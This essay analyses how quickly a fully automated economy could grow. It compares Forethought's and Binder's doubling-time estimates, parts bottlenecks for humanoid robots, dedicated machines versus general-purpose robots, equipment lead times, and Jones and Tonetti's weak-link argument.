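Dedicated machines matter more if the five-year guess is right. An Autofac would then take 26 weeks to copy itself, so one would become only four in a year. If half the work is making repetitive parts, and shared machines do almost all of that half, the copying time falls to 13 weeks and one Autofac becomes 16 in a year. Screws alone could hardly take up that half, since 5,000 hours at 3 minutes per screw would make 100,000 screws. The rest would have to be other parts a workshop needs in quantity, such as pins, bearing balls and gears.

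The proposal already includes dedicated equipment at a larger scale. It suggests one steel mill for every 15,000 Autofacs, because a small furnace loses too much heat to make steel efficiently.

Electronics are a harder problem, because each Autofac needs about a kilogram of electronics, grinding wheels and other supplies that it can't make. The imagined scenario has a billion Autofacs after three years. If each one copies itself every five weeks, half of the billion would be built in the last five weeks, and suppliers would have to deliver kits of these supplies at a rate of 5 billion a year. Unless the supplying factories also doubled their output every five weeks, the Autofacs would have to wait for kits.

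### Gears for a million humanoids

The supply of parts could also limit ordinary robot factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many humanoids the world could build each year if all parts of a given type went into them. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

| Part | Humanoids a year at current output |
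|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint. It trades speed for turning force, so a small, fast motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in the estimate needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Complicated hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are no problem, because other industries already use them in huge numbers.

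Gear makers generally use dedicated machines. The Autofac would cut a gear on its mill, one gap between teeth at a time. A gear hobber turns the gear and a screw-shaped cutter together, forming all the teeth in one continuous operation. If a mill needs a minute per tooth, a gear with 30 teeth takes half an hour. If a hobber takes two minutes, it makes more gears per dollar than the mill as long as it costs less than 15 times as much. Like a chip mounter, a hobber can switch to other products within its narrow family, so it can stay busy when production of one robot model ends.

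The limit of 500,000 may be too low for simpler robots. Unitree designs and produces its own planetary reducers. If its robot dogs have one in each of their 12 joints, the 2025 models alone used over 300,000, or a tenth of the world output that Denain and Rivière estimate. That is a lot for a company with $1.9 million of machinery, which suggests that outside firms cut many of the gears.

Reducer production can also grow. It requires accuracy to within micrometres but, unlike chipmaking, no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand for robots surges. If that increase took three years, output would double every 7 to 11 months.

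These estimates are for factories run by people and leave out robots building robots. They include the time needed to build a factory, which would also delay robots at first. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. An Autofac on its five-week schedule could copy itself at least five times before the Chinese factory opened, if others had already built the factories for its electronics.

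## Estimates for a fully automated economy: Forethought and Binder

Forethought and Damon Binder have both used American national statistics to estimate how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work, and both arrive at a doubling time of about a year. National statistics are more useful here than one company's accounts because they also cover suppliers, mines and power stations. Unitree's own machinery, for example, is less than 1% of the capital behind its robots, so its accounts can't show how fast an industrial base could double.

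### Forethought's estimate from manufacturing

The estimate Forethought trusts more compares the physical capital in American manufacturing with the value manufacturers add in a year. In 2022 they used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. The capital-output ratio, k, is therefore 2.1 years, close to the invented factory's k of 2.

Forethought prints both figures in billions but must mean trillions. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023) puts manufacturing value added at $2.8 trillion to $2.9 trillion a year in late 2022. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) values all private capital other than housing at $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022. $5.4 trillion would be about a sixth of that, which is plausible. The error doesn't change k because it affects both figures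 equally.

Forethought first converts the ratio directly into a doubling time of about two years, then adjusts it. (With compounding and 8% depreciation, the growth formula gives 1.7 years.) Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time slightly. Labour is very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would cost money too, but Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh these costs. AI that manages factories and directs robots better than people do could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Forethought's final estimate is "roughly 1 year or less".

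Most of the difference between two years and one comes from that last factor, which is a guess. Forethought notes that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average in the same firm, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But higher output per worker doesn't always mean higher output per dollar of machinery. Better management won't speed up a press that already makes 18 strokes a minute, though it can help where machines often wait, as in the Rockwell factory whose circuit boards took two to three times as long as simulations predicted.

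### Forethought's estimate from a robot's wages

The second estimate is of how long a humanoid would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot then pays for itself in five months.

| Step | Doubling time |
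|---|---|
| Robot earns back its $100,000 cost | 5 months |
| Robots also have to build new factories, and quickly | 1–2 years |
| AI replaces the paid engineers and managers | about 1 year or less |

The first correction is large because today's price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If owners spread a factory's cost over ten years, they recover a tenth of it from each year's robots. In an economy that doubles every year, they have to recover the whole cost in one year, which makes that part of the robot's cost ten times as high.

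With a two-year doubling time, the factory charge would be five times as high as now. A robot earns $480,000 in two years, or 4.8 times its price. Only part of the price pays for the factory, so the robot's earnings could cover the higher charge.

A deeper problem with using wages is that they are high partly because workers are scarce. An extra worker would be worth much less in an economy with a billion robots. Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the manufacturing data.

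A Forethought summary says that automated industry could copy itself about once a year, but the longer version gives an expected time of "a few years" for the first real doublings. For comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Input-output tables

Manufacturers buy electricity and ore from other industries, whose capital isn't part of the $5.4 trillion. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, includes those industries by using input-output tables, which are government statistics on what each industry buys from every other. For example, the tables cover aluminium smelters' purchases of electricity and ore, and aircraft makers' purchases of aluminium.

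The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder.

Binder divides the American economy of 2017 into 398 industries and adds figures for the equipment and buildings each one uses, how fast they wear out, and public infrastructure such as roads. If nobody consumes anything and all output goes back into production, then for every product

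output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

or, with all the industries in one equation,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's annual output, and g is the growth rate. A gives the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the capital it must replace each year per dollar of output, and B gives the capital it needs per dollar of annual output.

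With one industry, this is the same as the simpler growth formula, 1/k − d. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and requires $1 of capital, 8% of which wears out each year. Then 1 = 0.50 + 0.08 + g, so g is 0.42, or 42% a year. The industry adds 50 cents of value per dollar of capital, so k is 2 and the simpler formula also gives 0.42.

With 398 industries, the equation has to balance for every product while all industries grow at the same rate. A computer finds the mix of industries that allows this, and the resulting g is the maximum, or von Neumann, growth rate. In this mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, up from 1.1% today, and construction makes up 19.5%, up from 4.7%.

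Today's economy would need time to reach that mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double the first time. If half of all output went into investment and new capital took half a year to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3.

The results don't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries. The growth rate with free labour averages 0.54 a year, excluding two countries with unreliable data, which is the same as the rate for the United States in those tables. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39.

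### One robot for four workers

Binder first assumes that labour costs nothing, then adds the cost of robots and computers. Each robot body costs $30,000, works nearly around the clock and replaces about four people who each work 2,000 hours a year, so the cost is about $7,500 per worker replaced. AI software in a data centre controls the robots and does the office work. Each server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers, or about $3,300 per worker.

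The growth rates below are per year, with doubling times in brackets. Emergency utilization means every plant runs day and night, as in a war, but still stops for maintenance.

| Utilization | Free labour | Robots and computing at Binder's prices | Both ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production in existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
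| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

At emergency utilization, paying for robots and computing lowers growth only from 0.85 to 0.79, so cheaper robots can't speed up this economy much. Making both robots and computing free would shorten the doubling time by less than a month.

A tenfold cost increase has a much larger effect, but it doesn't cut growth tenfold, because most capital is still buildings and machinery. In a rough calculation that ignores depreciation, 1/g is the number of years of output tied up in capital, where g is the growth rate. It is 1.18 years with free labour and 1.27 with robots and computing, so robots and computing account for about 0.09 years. Raising that tenfold to 0.9 years gives a total of 2.1 years and a growth rate of 0.48, close to Binder's 0.46.

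### A slow robot is an expensive robot

If a $30,000 robot works at a tenth of a person's pace, an employer needs ten of them to do what one robot at full pace could do. The ten cost $300,000, exactly as much as one full-speed robot at ten times the price. In general,

robot capital per worker replaced = price of one robot / (4 × pace)

where a pace of 1 means as fast as a person. The 4 comes from working around the clock.

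| Robot | Pace | Robot capital per worker replaced |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | $7,500 |
| $30,000, with three robots sharing each post | 1 | $22,500 |
| $150,000 | 1 | $37,500 |
| $30,000 | 0.1 | $75,000 |
| $150,000 | 0.5 | $75,000 |
| $300,000 | 1 | $75,000 |

The last three robots all match the tenfold increase in Binder's table. One of them is the high-price humanoid working at half a person's pace, which is not an extreme case. Aitu's sewing robots, which work at 20% to 30% of a person's pace, would also match it if they cost $60,000 to $90,000 each.

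For the robots in between, the rough calculation gives a growth rate of about 0.69 if three $30,000 robots share each post and 0.61 for the $150,000 robot. Both figures also assume that computing costs rise as much as robot costs. This assumption is reasonable for a slow robot, whose software must run longer on each job, but it overstates the cost of an expensive one.

The equivalence covers only the robots themselves. Where robots need other equipment, slow ones are worse than expensive ones because they tie up more of it. If each robot needs a bench with $20,000 of tools, one fast $300,000 robot and its bench cost $320,000, while ten slow $30,000 robots and their benches cost $500,000. At a welding cell with one fixture, a slow loader could leave four welding arms idle.

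In August 2026 Binder wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. This seems inconsistent with the table, where the same increase cuts growth by 42% at emergency utilization and lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 18. After five years, the economy would be about 50 times its original size at the lower cost, but only 10 times at the higher cost. Binder may mean that growth would still be extraordinarily fast by present standards, which is true.

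### The machines already in the tables

In Binder's model, robots replace only paid workers. The capital in the 2017 tables already includes the press lines, can fillers and chip mounters that American factories own, so the robots do the manual tasks that people still do in mechanized factories. The model therefore doesn't compare robots with dedicated machines.

An economy could grow much more slowly if its robots had to replace the dedicated machines as well. For example, Nissan's newer press line makes about 180 times as many panels per dollar as forming robots do, excluding the cost of dies. Suppose an operation uses 1% of an economy's capital, and robots need 100 times as much capital as the dedicated machines to do it. Replacing the machines in that operation would about double the capital the economy needs for the same output and cut its growth rate by about half.

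The model also limits how much Drexler's chains of simple machines could add to growth, even if they did produce 1,000 times as much per dollar as robots. If the chains took over all the remaining manual tasks, growth would rise from 0.79 to at most 0.85, the rate with free labour. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the chains could raise growth from 0.46 to as much as 0.85. Growth would exceed 0.85 only if the chains outperformed the dedicated machines that factories already use.

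The capital data are too coarse to settle such comparisons. Binder has data on purchases for 398 industries but on total capital for only about 70 groups of industries, and gives every industry in a group the same capital per dollar of output. Machine tools and farm machinery therefore look equally capital-intensive, even if one industry uses much more equipment for the same output.

### Older factories used less capital

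Binder has also applied the method to American tables going back to 1947. The maximum growth rate with free labour more than halved over the next seven decades, as manufacturers replaced workers with more and better machines. This raised output per worker, but also the capital needed per unit of output. Binder gives the example of a steel mill that employed fifty workers in 1947 and only five in 2017, but needed far more machinery per ton of steel.

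Dedicated machines often produce more per dollar than robots do, but the machines of the past replaced people, who don't count as capital. A $10 million can filler takes less capital than 300 low-price humanoids and their benches, which cost $12 million together. But if the filler replaces 300 paid workers who use $3 million of benches, it adds $7 million to the capital needed to fill the same number of cans.

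The comparison with free labour unfairly favours the old methods, because they need more workers and so would need more robots. Binder's next calculation includes the cost of those robots. It covers 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across the decades, such as electricity and aluminium. For each product, a computer program selects the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Each method must use other inputs from the same year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses construction and legal services from 1972.

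| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 only | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Older methods too, for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

All three rows include construction delays and leave out offices, driver's cabs and other things that only people need. The last row is the least certain because it relies partly on comparing inflation-adjusted sales instead of tons or kilowatt-hours, and on rough engineering estimates of how much lighter equipment could be if it didn't have to last for decades. Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

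Going back to older methods makes sense only if robots are cheap. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so factories could save capital by using more robot labor and fewer dedicated machines. At ten times the cost, the figure would be up to 80% of the wage, and factories would have little reason to give up the machinery of 2017. Slow or costly robots would therefore slow growth both by requiring more capital themselves and by making the older, capital-saving methods less attractive.

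### A month for machine tools, 1.6 years for solar power

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for the industries that limit growth. For each one, Binder calculates how long its capital takes to produce the amount of the industry's own product that was used to build that capital. For electricity, the calculation includes the power used to build the power station and to make its steel and concrete, but not the power used to build the steel mill.

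| Industry | Payback time, present methods | Payback time, solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 days | 17 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

In the right-hand column, electricity also replaces the fossil fuels that other industries burn. The whole economy then grows at 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 with present methods. (The 1.15 is higher than the earlier 0.79 mainly because it leaves out capital and services that only human workers need.)

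Each payback time sets an upper limit on growth. An economy that depends on solar panels with a payback time of 1.566 years can't grow faster than 1/1.566, or 0.64 a year, even if its robots and machine tools cost nothing. The growth rate of 0.48 a year is about three-quarters of that limit, so electricity is the main constraint.

With present methods, it is less clear what limits growth. Binder calls energy the tightest bottleneck because oil and gas have the longest payback time, 41 days. But that payback time would allow a growth rate of 9 a year, so oil and gas alone can't explain why the economy grows no faster than 1.15 a year. Making all energy free would raise the rate only to about 1.5.

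The rest of the limit comes from industries' dependence on each other. Suppose a hammer factory's only equipment is saws and a saw factory's only equipment is hammers. Neither needs any of its own product, so each has a payback time of zero by this measure. But if each takes a year to make enough tools to equip a factory of the other kind, the pair's growth rate can't exceed 1 per year. Similarly, a machine-tool factory's payback time of 29 days leaves out the time other industries need to make its building, steel and electronics, so the factory can't necessarily copy itself in a month.

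Robots matter less than electricity in this economy as long as they stay cheap. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder projects that if plants run day and night, there will be more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. A hundred million robots would cost $3 trillion at $30,000 each, or 6% of the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in today's American economy. At $300,000 each, they would cost $30 trillion, a serious burden.

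Better solar technology could remove the electricity limit. Today's panels contain a lot of material to help them survive outdoors for decades. Binder describes a thin plastic panel that lasts one year, with batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. Such a system could double in about 16 days, including the factories that make it, construction delays and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. The design relies on solar cells and battery catalysts that nobody yet makes at scale, and on factory designs that an AI model helped to size. Binder thinks that if it worked, vehicles, robots and computer chips might become the new limit, because their supply chains are much longer.

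### Chips, oil and customers

One reader of the posts suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and new factories take years to build. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital needed, even at pessimistic prices, and that building more chip factories could make up for long lead times. He was sceptical but admitted that he hadn't studied the objection in detail, and that the bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables.

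The reader answered that it depends on whether huge spending can speed up such a complicated industry, and that the shortage might appear only after several doublings. The model can't settle this, because its tenfold test covers expensive computing but not the case where no amount of money can produce chips fast enough. Another commenter thought production of the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up quickly, but that simpler ones would be much easier.

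Binder estimates that an electrified economy would grow at 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the prices expected for 2030. A commenter pointed out that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More storage would require more capital, so 0.45 is probably too high for a purely solar economy that uses such batteries. With nuclear power, the estimate is 0.50 a year. Nuclear power wouldn't have the storage problem, but its large plants take longer to build.

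Binder estimates that oil could support only about a doubling of today's capital stock, which would rule out a tenfold larger economy with present methods. A commenter replied that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and natural gas. Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes and said the limit applied only to today's production methods.

A more basic objection is that production exists to satisfy customers, who wouldn't want a new car every other day. Another commenter answered that governments might build weapons without limit in an arms race. Binder adds that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double at least three times before meeting ordinary demand, but people might not choose to invest so much of it in the meantime.

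Consumption makes a large difference to the speed. Binder begins with 0.79 a year at emergency utilization and subtracts the effects of poorer ores and costlier energy, construction delays, and finally consumption:

| Included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
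| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The consumption figure comes from a standard economic model of how much people save when investment pays well. Binder thinks competition between companies and countries could push investment higher. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much within two years.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes those workers can learn the remaining task. If it requires years of training, the shortage would come much sooner.

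A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the growth rates are conditional on AI already being able to do all the work. Binder concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

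## From the gap between machines to the doubling time

Binder and Forethought both assume that dedicated machines will keep doing the work they do in American factories now. In a fast-growing economy, robots might have to do some of it instead, because a new product may not have enough orders to justify a press line, or its maker may not have time to wait for one. The effect on growth depends on how much more capital the robots need for the same work, and on how much of the economy's capital consists of dedicated machines.

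### Seven cases side by side

The speed ratio in the table below is the machine's hourly output divided by that of one robot, or of one parcel-sorting post staffed by three robots. The cost ratio is the machine's installed cost divided by that of the same robot or post, and dividing the speed ratio by the cost ratio gives the ratio per dollar. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the low-price humanoid and the second for the high-price one. The last column shows the annual output at which the machine reaches its full advantage, based on its reported capacity or on 7,000 hours of work.

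| Job and machine | Robot | Speed ratio | Cost ratio | Ratio per dollar | Output a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling printers, Eclipse station | Industrial arm | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 million |
| Sorting parcels, sorter with its loaders | Humanoids | 12 | 22 / 6 | 0.5 / 2 | 18 million |
| Filling cans, filler and seamer | Humanoid | 300 | 250 / 63 | 1.2 / 4.8 | 840 million |
| Wrapping bars, flow wrapper | Humanoid | 70 | 33 / 7 | 2 / 10 | 290 million |
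| Placing components, chip mounter | Humanoid | 57 | 13 / 2.7 | 4 / 21 | 290 million |
| Making pancakes, Popcake | Humanoid | 1.8 | 0.25 / 0.05 | 7 / 36 | 1.3 million |
| Stamping panels, Nissan's newer line | Forming cell | 3,500 | 19 | 180, without dies | 6.1 million |

None of the machines comes near Drexler's factor of 1,000. Several prices are guesses, including those of the filler, wrapper and mounter, but correcting them is unlikely to change the results a hundredfold.

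Speed is a poor guide to output per dollar. The can filler is 300 times as fast as a humanoid but produces at most five times as much per dollar. The pancake machine is less than twice as fast as a humanoid, but it beats the filler on output per dollar because it is so cheap. A filler gets its speed from a ring of valves, and a mounter from many nozzles and several heads, so most of the extra speed comes from extra parts that the buyer has to pay for.

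The press has a much larger advantage because it uses a different process from the robot arms, which have to trace the surface line by line. Screw-making machines differ from lathes in a similar way. Robots seem to be furthest behind when they have to shape material bit by bit, and much less so when they pick something up and put it somewhere else.

Most of these ratios shrink in proportion to orders. With a tenth of the orders in the last column, the mounter's advantage over the high-price humanoid falls from 21 to 2, and the filler has no advantage. A press, however, can stay busy by switching between designs. With $400,000 dies included, the press line's advantage is still about 160 for a part that sells 300,000 a year, but it is far smaller for short runs. Where a loader has to wait for another machine, as in BMW's welding cell, a faster loader may not increase output.

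### A model with four kinds of capital

Suppose that an economy needs $1.60 of capital for each dollar of annual output. The amounts in this table are invented for illustration:

| Kind of capital | Per dollar of annual output |
|---|---|
| Structures, such as factory buildings and power lines | $0.80 |
| Process plant, such as furnaces and chemical reactors | $0.50 |
| Dedicated machines for handling and forming | $0.20 |
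| Robots | $0.10 |

With depreciation of 8% a year and all output reinvested, the stock grows at 1/1.6 − 0.08 = 0.545 a year and doubles in 1.27 years. The next table shows what happens if robots take over some of the dedicated machines' work, or if the robots already in the model become free.

| Change | Capital per dollar of annual output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.60 | 1.27 years |
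| Robots needing 10 times the capital take over half the machines' work | $2.50 | 2.2 years |
| Robots needing 1,000 times the capital take over 1% of it | $3.60 | 3.5 years |
| The remaining robots cost nothing | $1.50 | 1.18 years |

In the second row, robots replace $0.10 of dedicated machines and cost $1.00. In the third, they replace only $0.002 of dedicated machines but cost $2.00, more than all the other capital together.

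In general, if robots need r times the capital and take over a share s of the machines' work, they add 0.2 × s × (r − 1) dollars of capital per dollar of annual output. The formula also gives the share they can take over before the doubling time reaches two years:

| Capital robots need, relative to the machine | Share of dedicated machines' work |
|---|---|
| 4.8 times, as in filling cans with high-price humanoids | 98% |
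| 10 times, as in wrapping bars with them | 41% |
| 21 times, as in placing components with them | 19% |
| 180 times, as in forming panels | 2% |
| 1,000 times, Drexler's estimate | 0.4% |

If every job were like filling cans, the economy could still double in two years with almost none of its dedicated machines, but it could hardly do without presses.

### Why the losses are larger than the gains

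A robot that replaces a dedicated machine can need any multiple of the machine's capital, so the possible loss has no limit. But a better way of doing a robot's present job can save no more than the robot costs now. In Binder's model, robots cost 10 cents per dollar of annual output. Equipment ten times as productive would save 9 cents of that, and Drexler's thousandfold improvement would save 9.99 cents. This is why Drexler's chains could add so little to growth in the model.

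The possible time saving is larger if robots are expensive. If the robots in the model cost ten times as much, the economy takes 2.2 years to double, and replacing them with nearly free machines would shorten that by a year. How much Drexler's argument matters for growth therefore depends on whether robots become cheap and fast.

Even free robots and free dedicated machines would leave $1.30 of buildings and process plant for each dollar of annual output, and the economy would still take a year to double. (Faster machines might save some buildings too, since one can filler takes up much less floor than 300 benches.)

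Robots that wear out quickly make the losses worse. If a third of all robots wear out each year, the doubling time rises only from 1.27 years to 1.31 when robots do none of the dedicated machines' work. When they do half of that work using ten times the capital, the doubling time rises from 2.2 years to 3.3, because the economy has to keep replacing a much larger stock of robots.

### Shares from official statistics

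The model's results depend on how much of the capital is dedicated machinery, so it helps to compare the invented shares with real ones. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis values privately owned structures other than housing at $21.2 trillion at the end of 2024 and equipment at $9.3 trillion, so structures were worth 2.3 times as much. In the model, structures are worth only slightly more than process plant and dedicated machines together.

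The national figures include offices, shops and hospitals, which an economy devoted to building more capital would need much less. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that construction and other capital have roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing economy, which is close to the model's assumption. The statistics don't separate a furnace from a press as the model does, so the division of equipment remains a guess.

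The table below shows doubling times in years under different assumptions. The second row divides the $1.50 of non-robot capital between structures and equipment in the national proportion. The third also raises that total to $2.08, the figure Forethought's numbers imply for American manufacturing. The last doubles the share of dedicated machines and reduces structures by the same amount.

| Structures / process plant / dedicated machines / robots | No change | Half the work at 10 times the capital | 1% at 1,000 times | Free robots |
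|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.04 / 0.33 / 0.13 / 0.10 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.44 / 0.45 / 0.18 / 0.10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.60 / 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 |

In every row, losing dedicated machines lengthens the doubling time by at least half a year, and free robots shorten it by little more than a month. The size of the increase varies a lot, though. When 1% of the work needs 1,000 times the capital, the doubling time ranges from 2.6 to 7 years.

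### Waiting for the machine

So far, the model has assumed that new equipment starts work immediately. Binder uses a simple one-sector equation to show what waiting does. Let a be the annual output per unit of capital and T the lead time in years. Output from T years ago becomes working capital today. In an economy growing at rate g, that output was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−gT), so

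g = a·exp(−gT)

The equation leaves out depreciation. The growth rate appears on both sides because the same wait forgoes more growth when growth is faster. The table applies the equation to a robot and to dedicated machines that take 18 months to arrive, the time Nissan needed to install its newer press line.

| Equipment | a | T | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1 | 0.1 years | 0.91 | 9.1 months |
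| Machine, 4 times as productive | 4 | 1.5 years | 0.95 | 8.7 months |
| Machine, 10 times as productive | 10 | 1.5 years | 1.3 | 6.2 months |
| Machine, 1,000 times as productive | 1,000 | 1.5 years | 3.7 | 2.2 months |

The fourfold advantage almost disappears, and a stock of machines 1,000 times as productive as the robots grows only four times as fast, because the robots are already building more robots before the factory's machines arrive.

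This gives a simple rule for when a machine is worth waiting for. If the stock of robots doubles twice during the extra wait, a machine has to be four times as productive to catch up. More generally,

longest worthwhile extra wait = doubling time × log₂(productivity ratio)

With the robots doubling every 9.1 months, a tenfold advantage is worth an extra wait of two and a half years, and the press's 180-fold advantage is worth more than five and a half years. The can filler's advantage of 1.2 to 4.8 times is worth between 2 and 21 months. With a doubling time of two years, these waits would be about 2.6 times as long.

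The one-sector equation exaggerates the problem because it treats each machine as if it could build its own copies. In the four-part model, dedicated machines are only an eighth of the capital. With lead times included, each kind of capital counts exp(gT) times as much, where g is the growth rate and T is the lead time. If lead times are 0.5 years for structures and process plant, 1.5 years for dedicated machines and 0.1 years for robots, the economy doubles in 1.7 years instead of 1.27. Cutting the lead time for dedicated machines to 0.1 years would reduce this to 1.6 years, and eliminating the lead time for structures and process plant instead would reduce it to 1.5.

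The 398-industry calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives similar results. Growth with cheap robots falls from 0.79 a year to 0.64 if equipment takes half a year to come into use, or to 0.68 if structures do. If both do, it falls to 0.58. Binder adds that the effective wait for a building is only about half its construction time, because the builders use much of the material in the later months.

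AI could shorten the wait by designing the machines, as Drexler proposes in *Toward deep automation*. But design may not be the slowest step for a press line. Mercedes-Benz waited more than two years for presses from Schuler, an established maker that presumably had much of the design ready. If part of that wait was a queue for Schuler's factory, more press factories would shorten it.

### Why mechanized factories came to need more capital

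Drexler's argument seems to conflict with Binder's finding that older American production methods would allow faster growth. The capital needed per unit of output increased over seven decades of buying simple, fast machines, though one might expect it to have fallen if these machines produce more per dollar than general-purpose robots.

One reason is that the machines replaced people, and people aren't counted as capital. A factory that pays a worker $50,000 a year and accepts a five-year payback time will spend up to $250,000 on a machine that replaces the worker. With Binder's robots, the same work needs only $7,500 of robot capital. A machine that costs $100,000 per worker replaced is therefore a good investment for the factory today, even though it needs far more capital than a cheap robot.

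Drexler compares dedicated machines with robots, but manufacturers were deciding whether to buy machines or hire workers. Some of the machines they bought, such as presses, would easily outperform a robot, but others made sense only because labour was expensive. In one of Binder's calculations, cheap robots lead half of all industries to use less than half as much machinery per unit of output and more than twice as many robots. Binder warns against taking this too seriously, because the calculation extrapolates from small differences in wages to a collapse in the cost of labour.

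The other reason is that manufacturers mechanized the easiest jobs first. Bottlers and screw makers handle identical objects that can go through a machine in a fixed position. Cables and cloth bend, which is one reason people still do so much of the work with them. Later machines did harder jobs, so they produced less per dollar. Hewlett-Packard's Eclipse, for example, was no more productive per dollar than robot arms.

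Economic theory gives a similar result. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) points out that when machines improve gradually, a firm switches a task from people to machines when both cost the same. The switch itself therefore saves nothing, and the gain comes afterwards, as the machines improve faster than people do.

A machine can thus get better at its own task while capital as a whole seems to become less productive. In an earlier version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti find that the productivity of capital in American private business fell by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, or almost 60% in total. They attribute this partly to what they call capital depletion, in which automation spreads the available capital over more tasks, leaving less for each. Binder's growth rate is a different measure, but it also fell, by more than half over a similar period.

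Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at automated tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people improved at their own tasks. This estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If automation was half as fast as those judgments imply, the minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

The history makes it less likely that Drexler's thousandfold gain applies to the remaining manual tasks. People still do many of these tasks because machines that perform a chain of simple motions do them badly. AI could change that by making better machine designs affordable, but a robot that can see and adjust its grip may well be cheaper.

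### Do the slowest tasks govern growth?

Jones and Tonetti's weak-link argument is that an economy's slowest-improving tasks limit its growth, even if machines become extremely good at everything else. For example, a car plant with unlimited windscreens can't make more cars than it has engines for.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like windscreens and engines. At σ = 1, unlimited output of a single task would be enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and the output of the other tasks stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

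(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than 1%. For cognitive work making up a third of the economy, the gain would be just under a fifth. These gains are surprisingly small for infinite productivity. The historical evidence points the same way. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate, at least 87% of the later growth in private-sector productivity would have been lost, even with machines improving as fast as they did. (This also relies on ChatGPT's estimates.)

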